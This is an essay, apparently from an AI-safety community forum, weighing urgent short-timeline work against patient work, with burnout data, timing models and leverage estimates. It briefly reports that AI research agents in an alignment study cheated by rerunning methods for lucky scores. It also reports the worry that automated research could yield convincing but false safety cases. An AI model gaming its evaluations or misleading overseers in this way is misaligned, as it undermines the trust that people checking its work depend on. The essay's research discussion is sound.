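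Tobes (2024), in *No-one in my org puts money in their pension*, recalled meeting an alignment researcher at a London party in the summer of 2022. The researcher said cheerfully that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, despite government incentives, because they all doubted they would need it. Tobes then spent weeks wondering whether to save less too. By the following February he felt a vague sense of doom most mornings, though he thought winter darkness, his anxious temperament and uncertain funding for his work might explain some of it.

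As a precedent, Mowshowitz recalls in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* that staff at the RAND Corporation, who planned for nuclear war, famously didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough. He thinks this was perhaps not so crazy, given how close the Cold War came to disaster. He is more critical of religious groups that expected Judgment Day on a particular date and often made poor decisions even by the standards of their own beliefs.

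People who miss pension contributions can make up for them by saving more later. Suppose someone stops saving £5,000 a year between the ages of 30 and 40, and that savings grow by 4% a year after inflation. At 65 they will have about £160,000 less. To make that up, they would have to save an extra £3,800 a year from 40 onwards, plus more to replace any employer contributions they had lost.

Other decisions are harder to reverse. One parent who works on AI risk wrote that he and his wife had indefinitely put off having a second child, which they both badly wanted, after his timelines became much shorter in 2020. He had also opted out of workplace pensions and was spending two-thirds of his time in San Francisco while his wife and child lived in Boston. If he had kept his 2019 timelines of thirty years, he would probably have settled in Boston, even if his work suffered somewhat. If AI comes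 late, he can move home, but the couple may no longer be able to have a second child.

These losses fall mainly on the people who choose them and on their families. They don't by themselves make anyone worse at their job, but Salamon thinks they might. She worries that people who shelve their deepest personal goals damage their ability to care about anything, though she calls this the hardest of her opinions to justify. Greenberg similarly thinks that neglected values pull harder the longer someone ignores them, until the person burns out. Rodriguez chose to have a child, and said she had to grieve for the part of her that wanted to work 80 hours a week.

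### What the surveys can tell

The best figures come from a survey that Greenberg's team ran for the 80,000 Hours episode. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. They worked on existential risk, animal welfare and other causes that effective altruists favour. Most were between 25 and 45 and had less than ten years in the field.

| Difficulty connected with the work | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
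| Trouble switching off | 68% |
| Feeling like an impostor | 60% |
| Some experience of burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death, their own or others' | 22% |

The median respondent reported six difficulties. About half (52%) said these at least moderately reduced their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder.

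People under strain may have been more likely to respond, which would inflate the figures, while people who had burned out and left the field were probably missing, which would lower them. The published results don't separate AI safety workers from animal welfare workers, or people who expect AI in three years from people who expect it in thirty. They therefore show that burnout is common among people who might have short timelines, but can't show that short timelines cause it.

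Other demanding careers produce similar numbers. In an international survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. Much of AI safety resembles postdoctoral work, with fellowships of a few months, repeated applications and few permanent jobs. People who believe they are saving the world may also prefer to blame their distress on the importance of their work rather than on a short contract. Others reply that AI safety has far more money than academia, so similar levels of distress suggest that the subject itself adds to the distress.

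Urgency can also cause bad working conditions. A commenter on Salamon's post attributed most burnout to heavy expectations, little support and a promised community that never appeared. Salamon replied that she had heard people excuse such conditions by saying that AI risk is an emergency. Four years later, a participant in a summer residency at Constellation, a workplace shared by many AI safety organisations in the San Francisco Bay Area, described a similar problem in *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*. Some senior people were excellent in a crisis but unreliable at ordinary follow-through, perhaps because clear instructions and useful feedback seem unimportant when everything is urgent.

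One resident there arrived well connected and fairly sure about making a major life change to work on AI safety, but burned out quickly and went back towards a more conventional career. Workload alone didn't seem to explain the burnout, since work was also present at lunch, at home and at parties. A senior programme manager suggested that people in this field burn out even when they don't work the longest hours, because the moral stakes make it hard to justify stopping.

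There are also cases on the other side. Some of Greenberg's respondents said their anxiety fell once they started working on the problem, and a couple complained that the survey gave them no way to say so. A commenter on Valentine's post had worked about as hard as he could since 2015, and expected to do the same if the deadline moved five years closer or 15 years further away. His spells of burnout had more to do with where he worked than with timelines. Tobes met a doctoral student who was miserable because nobody in his laboratory took AI risk seriously. A year later the student had quit and felt much better, though he still thought AI would probably kill him.

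Burnout is common among people who work on these problems, but the evidence that short timelines cause it is still anecdotal. The anecdotes fit that explanation best when people face a near deadline and have no clear task and no life outside the field.

### A sprint against a steady pace

We can calculate how much work a person would lose by burning out without knowing how often urgency causes burnout. Suppose one person works at 130% of a normal pace for three years and then stops for good, while another works at 100% for ten years. AI arrives at the end of either year three or year ten, and only work done before it arrives counts.

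If AI arrives at year three, the sprinter has done 3.9 years' worth of work and the steady worker 3. If it arrives at year ten, the sprinter has still done 3.9 and the steady worker 10. The sprint therefore gains 0.9 in the early case and loses 6.1 in the late one. With p as the chance of early arrival, the sprint wins if:

0.9 × p > 6.1 × (1 − p)

That requires p to be above 6.1 ÷ 7, or about 87%. If every year of work counts triple when AI is early, the gain rises to 2.7 and the threshold falls to 6.1 ÷ 8.8, or about 69%. If p is 50%, each year of work would have to count almost seven times as much when AI is early. If p is 20%, the chance Ord gives for the next *five* years, it would have to count 27 times as much.

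These thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that the sprinter never comes back.

| After the three-year sprint | Work done by year ten | Chance of early arrival needed | The same, if early work counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops for good | 3.9 | 87% | 69% |
| Works at half pace | 7.4 | 74% | 49% |
| Rests for a year, returns at 75% | 8.4 | 64% | 37% |
| Rests for a year, returns at 100% | 9.9 | 10% | 4% |

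If people who overwork and burn out recover fully after a year off, they lose almost nothing, and working that hard is a good bet for nearly anyone. The disagreement about urgency and burnout is therefore largely about whether people recover. Nobody seems to have followed burnt-out AI safety workers for long enough to find out.

The steady worker might also quit within ten years, since many of Greenberg's respondents had thought about leaving. If they quit after six years, the threshold for a sprinter who stops for good falls from 87% to 70%.

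Other assumptions favor sprinting. Working 30% more hours may not produce 30% more output. If it produces only 15% more, the threshold rises to 94%, or 83% with early work counted triple. In the discussion of Valentine's post, one participant claimed that people can work more than 40 hours a week for about 12 weeks before it backfires. Another asked for evidence and thought 70 hours was reasonable for someone who feels good. A sprinter who collapses before about two years and four months will have done less than the steady worker, even if AI arrives at year three.

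The steady worker catches up after 3.9 years, so a sprinter who stops for good will be behind if AI arrives in year five or six, which many people would call early.

One reply to Valentine proposed the reverse order, in which most people relax now and sprint harder as the end gets near. Someone who works steadily for seven years and then sprints for three has done 10.9 years' worth of work by year ten, more than anyone in the table. If AI comes at year three without warning, they have done only 0.9 years' less work than if they had sprinted from the start. The reply made exceptions for a few people who should always sprint as a hedge, and for anyone who really believes the end is less than two years away.

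In November 2026 the AI Futures team came close to that second exception. But its model hadn't predicted the latest acceleration, so anyone waiting for a clear signal to sprint may get it late. People who share the team's forecast can reasonably work unusually hard in 2027. They would also be wise to keep some savings and plan a long rest for 2028, since the last row of the table depends on their returning to work.

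## Can work for a late arrival simply be done later?

The strongest reply to the case against urgency is that slow work can be done later. A reader of Delaney's post on timelines argued that people should do urgent work first and slow work afterward, if they still can. On this argument, urgent work has to happen now in case AI arrives early, and slow work loses little by waiting if AI arrives late. For example, someone who works flat out in 2027 and rests in 2028 could still begin a doctorate or a book in 2029.

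The reply turns Delaney's point about option value into a rule that urgent work should come first. That order can make sense even to someone who thinks AI is unlikely to arrive early, because if AI takes 20 years, three years of urgent work still leave 17 for slow work.

The rule works only if people realise in time that AI is late, can then move their effort, and haven't lost anything in the meantime that they can't get back.

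### Two older papers on timing

In 2014, Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* recommended nearly the opposite order, with recruiting and training first and most of the specific research later. A recent survey of experts had given a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, so most of the risk seemed decades away. Ord argued that it is hard to see far ahead which work will be useful. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that a different risk mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought specific research could easily be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later, but an hour spent building a movement, or steering it in a better direction, could be worth ten times as much if it came early.

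According to an addendum to the essay, a major reason to do some specific research early after all is that a risk that arrives soon will be more neglected. The addendum credits this point to Owen Cotton-Barratt, who put it into two models in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). He compared AI arriving within 20 years ("soon") with AI arriving in the following five decades ("later"). He assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the work done on it, so an extra unit of work is worth less when more work will be done in total.

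In the first model, work done today has no effect on how much other people do in future:

value of soon work ÷ value of later work = (pₛ ÷ pₗ) × (nₛ ÷ nₗ) × (rₗ ÷ rₛ)

Here *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant today's work would be to it, and *r* is the total work people will have done on it by the time they need a solution. Median guesses by researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute put the three ratios at 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Multiplied together, these make work on the soon case about three times as valuable.

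In the second model, work leads to more work, so a field that is 1% ahead today stays 1% ahead. The value of new work then depends on how much work each problem has already had. The median guess was that the later problem had received three times as much as the soon one. Work on the soon problem is therefore worth 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, times as much as work on the later one, which makes the later work about 1.5 times as valuable.

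Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay somewhere between the models and concluded that neither kind of work was worth vastly more than the other. The guesses varied so much that the first model gives 0.12 with the lowest guesses for all three ratios and about 150 with the highest.

The "urgent work first" reply is much more convincing if the first model is right. A missing year of research then hardly matters, because other people will do many times as much before anyone needs the answer. If the second model is right, a missing year leaves the field permanently smaller. It is therefore fairly safe to postpone an isolated piece of research, but not the work that brings in new researchers.

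In practice, it is hard to separate doing research from building a movement. A reader of Ord's essay, which first appeared with the Global Priorities Project, objected that a movement needs something to form around. The reader argued that people who do interesting research attract researchers, while people who talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it. Ord had allowed for some of this, since early research can give a subject academic credibility. The objection also supports the case for urgent work, because a good urgent project can attract researchers too.

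### Would anyone notice that AI is late?

A long slump in AI would make it clear to everyone that it was time for slow work. But AI could also be late without a slump, if it keeps improving and the transformation always seems a few years off. Kokotajlo's median forecast for expert-level AI was further off in January 2026 than two years earlier. Ord writes in his Forethought essay that the uncertainty is very unlikely to be resolved "until the events are upon us". He was warning governments not to wait for certainty before preparing for early AI, but people waiting for proof that AI is late face the same difficulty.

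Suppose someone always thinks there is a 20% chance of AI arriving in the next year, which puts their median forecast about three years away. If a year passes without AI, the forecast is still about three years away, so urgent work still comes first. At those odds, there is an 11% chance that ten years will pass without AI. By then the person will have done no slow work, although no single decision was unreasonable.

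A sensible forecaster would revise their estimates during those ten years. Suppose a person is evenly split between a fast view, in which AI has a 30% chance of arriving in any year, and a slow view, in which it has 5%. After five years without AI, their confidence in the fast view should have dropped to 18%, and their estimate of the chance that AI arrives in the following year should have dropped from 17.5% to about 9.5%. That drop is large enough to justify changing course. If AI takes 20 years, they still have 15 left. If it takes 12, they have seven, which is enough for a doctorate and some research but not for building a field from nothing.

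Planning to do slow work later assumes that nothing will revive belief in short timelines in the meantime. In practice, each impressive new model will revive it somewhat, sometimes rightly, as in 2026. People with such a plan would be safer if they wrote down in advance what would make them start, such as AI research still not being automated by a set date.

Ord's own career shows how easily work can keep being put off. If he had started another book when *The Precipice* came out in 2020, instead of assuming there was no time, it could have been influencing people by 2025.

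### Can people and money switch?

Even if people notice in time, they may find it hard to switch. Researchers can move from urgent work to other problems, but MacAskill and Taylor add in Forethought's essay on leverage that not all work for long timelines "can be costlessly deferred".

Money may be harder to count on than people. According to MacAskill and Taylor, the AI safety community would be fairly rich if AI came soon, because of investments in frontier AI companies. They also think a slump that crashes those companies' valuations is more likely if timelines are long, so the money could shrink just when it was needed for slow work.

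Funding for AI safety has collapsed before. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* estimated that effective altruism's funding had grown by about 37% a year from 2015 to 2021, and named the FTX Foundation among the funders whose spending it was meant to guide. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation, went bankrupt in November 2022.

Influence may not last either. Many safety researchers now work at the leading AI companies or collaborate with them. MacAskill and Taylor expect this influence to decrease if AI takes longer, because the field will be more crowded, and governments or Chinese developers may be in charge. That is a good reason to use the influence now, as the reply recommends, but it also means people who switch later may start from a weaker position.

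Some slow work also takes a minimum amount of time. In 2014 Ord was less certain of this than of his other reasons for starting early. He noted that examples from business suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most, and he did not know how much longer deep research would need. If a couple of years is typical, a three-year delay does little harm to most research projects.

New fields seem to take longer to build. Dafoe was already trying to found the field of AI governance in about 2016. If he had waited until ChatGPT made the subject's urgency clear, the field would have been three to four years old when Ord praised it, instead of about ten. Governments that wanted advice in 2023 would have found far fewer people who had thought about the subject. But there was much less urgent AI safety work to do in 2016, so Dafoe gave up less by starting early than a founder would today. His example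 is good evidence that fields take years to build, but weaker evidence that founding one should come before urgent work now.

### Could AI do the missing research?

AI might later do the slow research much faster than people could today. Advocates of waiting sometimes compare this to space travel. A probe launched towards Alpha Centauri in 2040 might overtake one launched in 2025, because engines will have improved. Similarly, a theorist who starts a ten-year project now may find that AI can do it in a month in 2032.

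*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) offers some evidence for this. Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran an experiment through Anthropic's fellowship programme in which they asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour in small AI models, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed ways of retraining the model, tested each for about half an hour on a single chip and shared their results.

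The agents improved the models on all ten problems, and their best methods also worked on tests they had not seen. The team then compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and suggested methods for seven of the problems. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. They cost about $4 an hour to run, while the team paid the researchers $150 an hour.

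The comparison gives the agents an advantage. They could test an idea, see its score and improve it, while the people could not revise theirs. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. According to Anthropic, the agents' methods closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception and the human ideas closed 20%, but the best human idea came much closer.

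In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, while Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% for the released model. If a weaker model can usually help align a stronger one, much of today's engineering work on alignment could wait.

But the agents were adding to years of human work. People had already built tests for all ten problems, and the agents relied heavily on published research. On flattery, 98% of their methods used one published technique. When the team took away the agents' literature survey, the share of the gap they closed on flattery fell from 29% to 21%, though this was a single run. If nobody does the early work on a problem, agents will have no test to improve on and no literature to read.

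*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* also lists reasons for caution. The agents may do worse on open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a model works for days. Experiments on it would be slow, so alignment could improve more slowly than AI's abilities. The team caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning a method in the hope of a lucky score, but none of these became a reported result. A version of the study published in 2026 has a more accurate title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

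The work that people are most tempted to postpone, such as the theory of how a reasoning system makes decisions, is often the hardest to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when a task has no clear standard of success and human judgement of it is systematically flawed, AI systems doing research could produce a convincing but false case that a dangerous system is safe, even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone. Human researchers make these errors too, but if people leave all the theory to AI, they will understand it less well and be less able to catch the AI's mistakes.

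In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), Vladimir Nesov argued that unfinished theory is useful even if AI arrives soon, because people can direct AIs to continue it. Without it, they would have to rely more on AI's judgement about what to study. In a reply, Charbel-Raphaël estimated that such research would be about a tenth as useful as it would otherwise be, and thought that handing AI a mistaken theory might even entrench bad ideas. In the Anthropic experiment, agents that started from a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, which gives his view some support. But both groups had read the same human literature, and the problems were the kind that agents can solve by trial and error.

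The more likely AI is to work on a question later, the less slow research on it is worth today. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will later do a hundred times as much work on a question as people can do now, and otherwise it will do none. Work on the question today is then worth about half as much as it would be without that prospect. If the chance is 90%, it is worth about a tenth as much, which matches Charbel-Raphaël's figure. Suppose a researcher's slow project would be three times as valuable as the alternative if AI did no work on it. The researcher should continue if the chance is 50% and stop if it is 90%.

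A late arrival could make more AI help available. MacAskill and Taylor think that if AI research is automated late, progress afterwards is likely to be slower. People would then have longer to use AI workers that are about as capable as humans but still under their control. This is a reason to postpone research, but a much weaker reason to postpone training and political work, which depend on people gaining experience and trust.

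### What later effort can repair

Even where slow work can wait, doing it later addresses only the opportunity cost of urgent action, not the direct harm that action may do in the meantime. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt worried that if work on early-arrival scenarios grew too large and conveyed too much confidence, it might "look silly" when AI didn't arrive and make it harder to get attention for the more likely case of late arrival. He thought people could guard against this. AI 2027 was more careful than most forecasts but didn't entirely avoid the problem.

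A lost reputation can recover, as the renewed interest in AI risk in 2026 showed, but much of that recovery was due to unplanned incidents. A race is harder to undo. Companies can pause and governments can negotiate, but neither can get back the years of preparation already lost to the race. A race that makes AI arrive sooner also leaves less time for the slow work that people planned to do later.

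The harms in the table are ordered from easiest to hardest to repair with later effort. Neglected work has two rows because research and training differ so much. The order is a judgement, since nobody has measured how fully any of these harms can be repaired.

| Harm | Can later effort repair it? | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected research | Mostly, if people notice in time that AI is late; AI may do the parts that are easy to check | Theory that needs many successive steps, and the understanding people need to check AI's work |
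| Burnout | Often, if people rest and come back, though nobody has good figures | Experienced people who leave for good, and private choices such as not having a child |
| Neglected training and field-building | Partly, because a field can grow again but will start from a smaller base | The people whom the missing recruits would have taught |
| Lost credibility | Partly, over several years, and sooner if events bear the warnings out | Decisions that governments make while they aren't listening |
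| A faster race | Hardly; a pause can buy time but can't restore what has gone | Years of preparation, and trust between rival countries |

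## Are the harms large enough to outweigh the extra leverage?

In the payoff model, urgent work does three units of good if AI comes early, while patient work does one unit if AI comes late. That threefold advantage was only an illustration. In a January 2026 research note for Forethought, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor tried to estimate how leverage varies with AI's arrival date, and concluded that it is not clearly higher if AI comes early.

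### What a reduction in risk is worth

MacAskill and Taylor compared three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. For each date, they asked how much good a person could do if this happened by then, leaving aside how likely it was.

One way to estimate the value of work on preventing an AI takeover is to multiply how much a person can reduce the chance of a takeover by how good the future would be without one. The quality of the future is measured on a scale where a takeover scores 0 and the best achievable future scores 1. People who defend the short-timelines wager usually discuss only the reduction in risk, but reducing the risk by a percentage point does more good if the future without a takeover would be better.

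To estimate the second number, they assumed that almost all the value of the future lies in reaching a near-best future. They broke the chance of doing so into steps, each conditional on the ones before, and multiplied the probabilities. They set the probability of the final step, reaching such a future once everything else has gone right, to 1 for every date because they had no strong view about how it varies by date.

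| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or engineered pandemics | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding mistakes in developing those values and combining them with other people's | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
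| Value of the future, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

Extreme concentration of power here means fewer than 20 people controlling roughly all the world's resources. MacAskill is far more pessimistic than Taylor about people's values, so his totals are much lower, but the choice of date depends only on the ratio between the values for each date. The 2035 value is 1.29 times the 2027 value for Taylor and 1.54 times for MacAskill. So someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point if AI came in 2035 should focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by more than about 1.3 points (Taylor) or 1.5 points (MacAskill) if AI came then.

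Taylor and MacAskill also both rate 2035 above 2045, Taylor by a factor of 1.93 and MacAskill by a factor of 1.58. Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16 rather than 0.14, which would lower her ratio to about 1.75.

In their estimates, 2027 scores lower than 2035 mainly because AI would then improve very fast. One company or government could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody else could stop it, and a small group could seize control of that company or government. Taylor puts the risk of such a coup in a dominant United States at 22% in 2027, 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045. Slower progress would give institutions more warning, and probably more help from AI that people still controlled.

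If the three units in the payoff model measured only reductions in risk, these ratios would shrink them. At a 50% chance of early arrival, dividing both early payoffs by 1.29 or 1.54 lowers the break-even harm from 1.8 to 1.2 or 0.9, respectively. At a 25% chance, the wager then loses slightly even if urgency does no harm.

### The role given to China

The value for 2045 is low mostly because China is more likely to pull ahead by then. Taylor puts the chance that China gains a decisive advantage at 10% in 2027, 30% in 2035 and 50% in 2045, and estimates that about half of those cases would end in extreme concentration of power. MacAskill puts the chance that the United States beats China to AGI at 95%, 80% and 50% for the same dates.

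One reader objected that this was a major premise with almost no explanation, and asked whether MacAskill and Taylor thought America's lead was luck that would run out. They do give reasons. China may learn to make advanced chips at home, and rapid AI progress that starts later is more likely to depend on producing chips in bulk, where China's ability to expand industry would help. Ord's point about export controls adds to these reasons. These arguments support raising China's chance, but they don't show why it should reach 50%.

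As a rough test of how much Taylor's figures depend on the premise about China, suppose China's chance stays at 10% throughout and the United States takes the difference. The chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power then rises to about 88% in 2035 and 90% in 2045. The 2035 future becomes about 1.4 times as valuable as the 2027 one, and the 2045 future comes within about a tenth of the 2027 one's value. The estimates for people's values are also lower because of China, so a full correction would probably raise the value of the later futures further. Rejecting the premise therefore strengthens the case for preparing for later dates.

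China could also matter more in 2027 than the authors think. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Such a theft would make an American lead less secure and might make a future in which AI arrives early less valuable.

MacAskill and Taylor put little weight on the numbers. They call the note rough and describe many of their inputs as "illegible guesses". They initially expected the future to be worth more on longer timelines, because early arrival seemed so chaotic, but lost confidence in that as they worked through the estimates. A slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have ranked 2027 first. They consider the ratios less important than the general point that anyone comparing dates has to ask how much a success would be worth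 as well as how easy it would be to achieve.

### Different dates for different people

How much a person can reduce the risk for a given AI arrival date depends on what they have to offer. With more time, a field can build up money, researchers and knowledge, and find more projects worth funding. But governments and other philanthropists will also have done more by then, and the remaining risk will probably be smaller, leaving less for any one person to remove.

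The authors think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately probably meet the 30–50% threshold and should favour the earlier dates. They are less convinced that funders do, because large budgets are hard to spend quickly. If AI comes later, a funder may also be able to employ as many equally skilled AI workers as a project needs without having to recruit them. The authors therefore advise funders to focus on 2035.

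Some work aims to make the future better without changing the risk of a takeover, such as preventing coups that use AI or improving how societies reason about what is true. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance that humanity avoids a takeover. If that chance were, for illustration, 60% in 2027 and 90% in 2045, the same improvement would be worth 50% more in 2045.

MacAskill and Taylor expect the chance of avoiding a takeover to rise with time, because the field will have grown and slower progress lets people use weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones. However, today's methods may be unusually safe, because current models learn a lot about human values from human writing. A system trained from scratch to win a strategy game would not, and a later arrival makes an unfamiliar design more likely. They still think later is safer. Since they don't know when people could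 improve the future most, they tentatively advise people doing this kind of work to aim at something like 2045. Delaney also lists the better prospects for the best futures as a reason to act on longer timelines, and China's influence as the main consideration against it.

### Costs missing from the estimate

MacAskill and Taylor count opportunity costs throughout, such as lost growth and work that loses value if postponed, but they don't count lost credibility, a faster race or burnout.

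The paper comes closest to counting these harms when it warns that movements can fizzle out, a risk it would include in the growth rate. Burnout could be included there too, since a field that loses people grows more slowly. Lost credibility fits less well because it lowers what each remaining person can achieve. A race doesn't fit at all, because the paper compares three fixed arrival dates for AI and so can't count the damage done by an action that moves AI from 2045 to 2038.

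Their calculation can also include a harm from urgent work. Suppose urgent work would let a researcher cut takeover risk by two points if AI arrives in 2027, while patient work would cut it by one point if AI arrives in 2035. Neither plan helps if AI arrives at the other date, and the two dates are equally likely. With MacAskill's ratio, urgent work is ahead by 2 to 1.54. That lead disappears if the researcher's warnings also make officials less willing to listen and so raise the risk in 2035 by 0.3 points. With Taylor's ratio, the risk would have to rise by about 0.55 points to erase the lead. So if early and late arrival are about equally likely, a harm between a third and a half the size of the good that patient work would have done can reverse the choice.

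### Hedging or betting?

In an essay for Forethought, Ord argues that the world hedges too little against AI arriving early, while the people most worried about AI may have moved from hedging against early arrival to betting on it. Everyone in this dispute agrees that early arrival deserves some extra attention, but they disagree about how much extra attention still counts as a hedge.

One way to distinguish a hedge from a bet on early arrival is to assume, as Cotton-Barratt did, that each doubling of effort on a problem adds the same amount of good. A field should then divide its effort in proportion to probability multiplied by leverage. Suppose work aimed at early arrival has three times the leverage of work aimed at late arrival. At Ord's one-in-five chance of early arrival, the weights are 0.6 for early and 0.8 for late, so 43% of effort should go to early arrival. By this standard,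 that share is still a hedge, even though it is more than twice the probability of early arrival. A field that gave early arrival 70% of its effort would be making a bet.

A reader who replied to Ord accepted his broad distribution but still thought most people should focus on short timelines. The reader shared most of Delaney's reasons and also expected people to think more clearly about events that feel near. The reader thought work aimed at late arrival would be less useful if AI came early than work aimed at early arrival would be if AI came late. The reader gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five.

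For someone who thinks early arrival is 50% likely, with the same threefold leverage, it deserves 75% of the effort. To them, the split that Ord would call a bet is a hedge, so much of the dispute over hedging and betting is about probability.

Direct harm changes these shares gradually. The second column of shares is based on the assumption that if the whole field worked urgently and AI came late, the damage would cancel the gain from doubling the field's patient work. The third column is based on twice as much harm. In both, the harm is proportional to how much of the field works urgently.

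| Chance of early arrival | Best share for early arrival, no direct harm | With the harm | With twice the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 43% | 34% | 27% |
| 50% | 75% | 71% | 67% |
| 67% | 86% | 84% | 83% |

Even a large harm justifies moving only some of the field's people away from urgent work, and rarely justifies abandoning that work. The harm matters most at Ord's odds, where doubling it cuts the effort devoted to early arrival by more than a third.

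The reader was most sympathetic to the objection that a large part of the field should work on improving the future, where later dates may offer more leverage, but accepted neither claim at present. Suppose half the field did such work, and it had half as much leverage if AI came early as if it came late. At a 50% chance of early arrival, that case would deserve a third of that half's effort and three-quarters of the other half's, or 54% overall.

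Others think the field neglects later dates regardless of its forecasts. One reader of MacAskill and Taylor's note blamed social biases for this. A participant in another discussion thought the typical forecast among effective altruists was about right, but that they did too little to prepare for the half of cases in which AI arrives after their median date. People working urgently could take some of Ord's advice for those cases without giving up much. For example, they could follow daily AI news less closely and be slower to compromise their values to please whoever runs the companies and governments now.

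### The probability after November

Whether the harms outweigh the extra leverage depends so heavily on the chance of AI arriving early that METR's report on Anthropic matters more here than most of the evidence about harms. Its central result, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in Anthropic's computing power did not cause this, which leaves AI's help with development as the most likely cause.

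Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR named several weaknesses in its estimate of AI progress. The benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement. Progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. Employees guessed in informal polls that the newest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR treated that as very weak evidence. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that judgement because its view of the obstacles changed several times during the study. But progress could exceed the estimate if AI takes over more of the research.

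On this evidence, a sceptic can reasonably put the chance that AI research is automated early below 50%, but 20% has become harder to defend. Todd found that allowing six to 18 months for what the heads of AI companies expected within six months would have worked quite well over the period he scored. If the same correction applies to the AI Futures team, its forecast of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 moves to early 2030 at the latest, which still counts as early arrival. The correction is based on only 18 months of forecasts, and it may fail for a milestone that nobody has reached before.

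Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, but they are urging an industry-wide pause, so anyone applying the wager needs to allow for the chance of one. Someone who sees an 80% chance of early arrival without a slowdown, and a 20% chance that a slowdown postpones AI past the five-year mark, should put the overall chance of early arrival at 64%. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to the Indian Express, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Trump opposed it.

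### A researcher, a funder and a student

A reader of Delaney's post suggested a grid with actions as rows and arrival dates as columns, with a rough rating in each cell, so that actions worth taking at any date would stand out. The table below does something similar for three people. The researcher works on safety at an AI company and already knows its models well. The funder has a large budget for AI safety. The student is an undergraduate with no experience in the field.

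All the numbers are illustrative. One unit is the good done by a year of that person's patient work or grants if AI comes late, meaning more than five years from now. The ranges for the harms are based on thin evidence, and a range that starts at zero means the harm might not occur.

| | Researcher | Funder | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent work, AI early | 4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Patient work, AI early | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
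| Urgent work, AI late, before direct harm | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Patient work, AI late | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harm from lost credibility | 0–0.1 | 0–0.3 | 0–0.1 |
| Harm from a faster race | 0–0.6 | 0–0.5 | 0–0.1 |
| Harm from burnout | 0.1–0.5 | 0–0.1 | 0.1–0.8 |
| Total direct harm | 0.1–1.2 | 0–0.9 | 0.1–1.0 |

If AI arrives late, patient work is worth more than urgent work, by 0.4 for the researcher, whose skills carry over well, and by 0.6 for the funder and the student. This gap represents the harm from neglected research and training. The researcher speaks little in public but may help the company build better models. The funder might pay for a campaign built around a date that passes without AI arriving. The student has the most to lose from burnout because their whole career is ahead of them.

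Putting these figures into the break-even formula gives the following results.

| | Chance of early arrival needed, lowest to highest harm | Break-even harm at 20% | At 50% | At 67% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 13–31% | 0.48 | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| Funder | 38–60% | −0.35 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Student | 47–67% | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The researcher should work urgently at a 50% chance of early arrival, even if every harm is at the worst end of the range. At Ord's 20%, the decision depends on how large the harms are, especially the harm from the race, which could exceed the break-even figure by itself.

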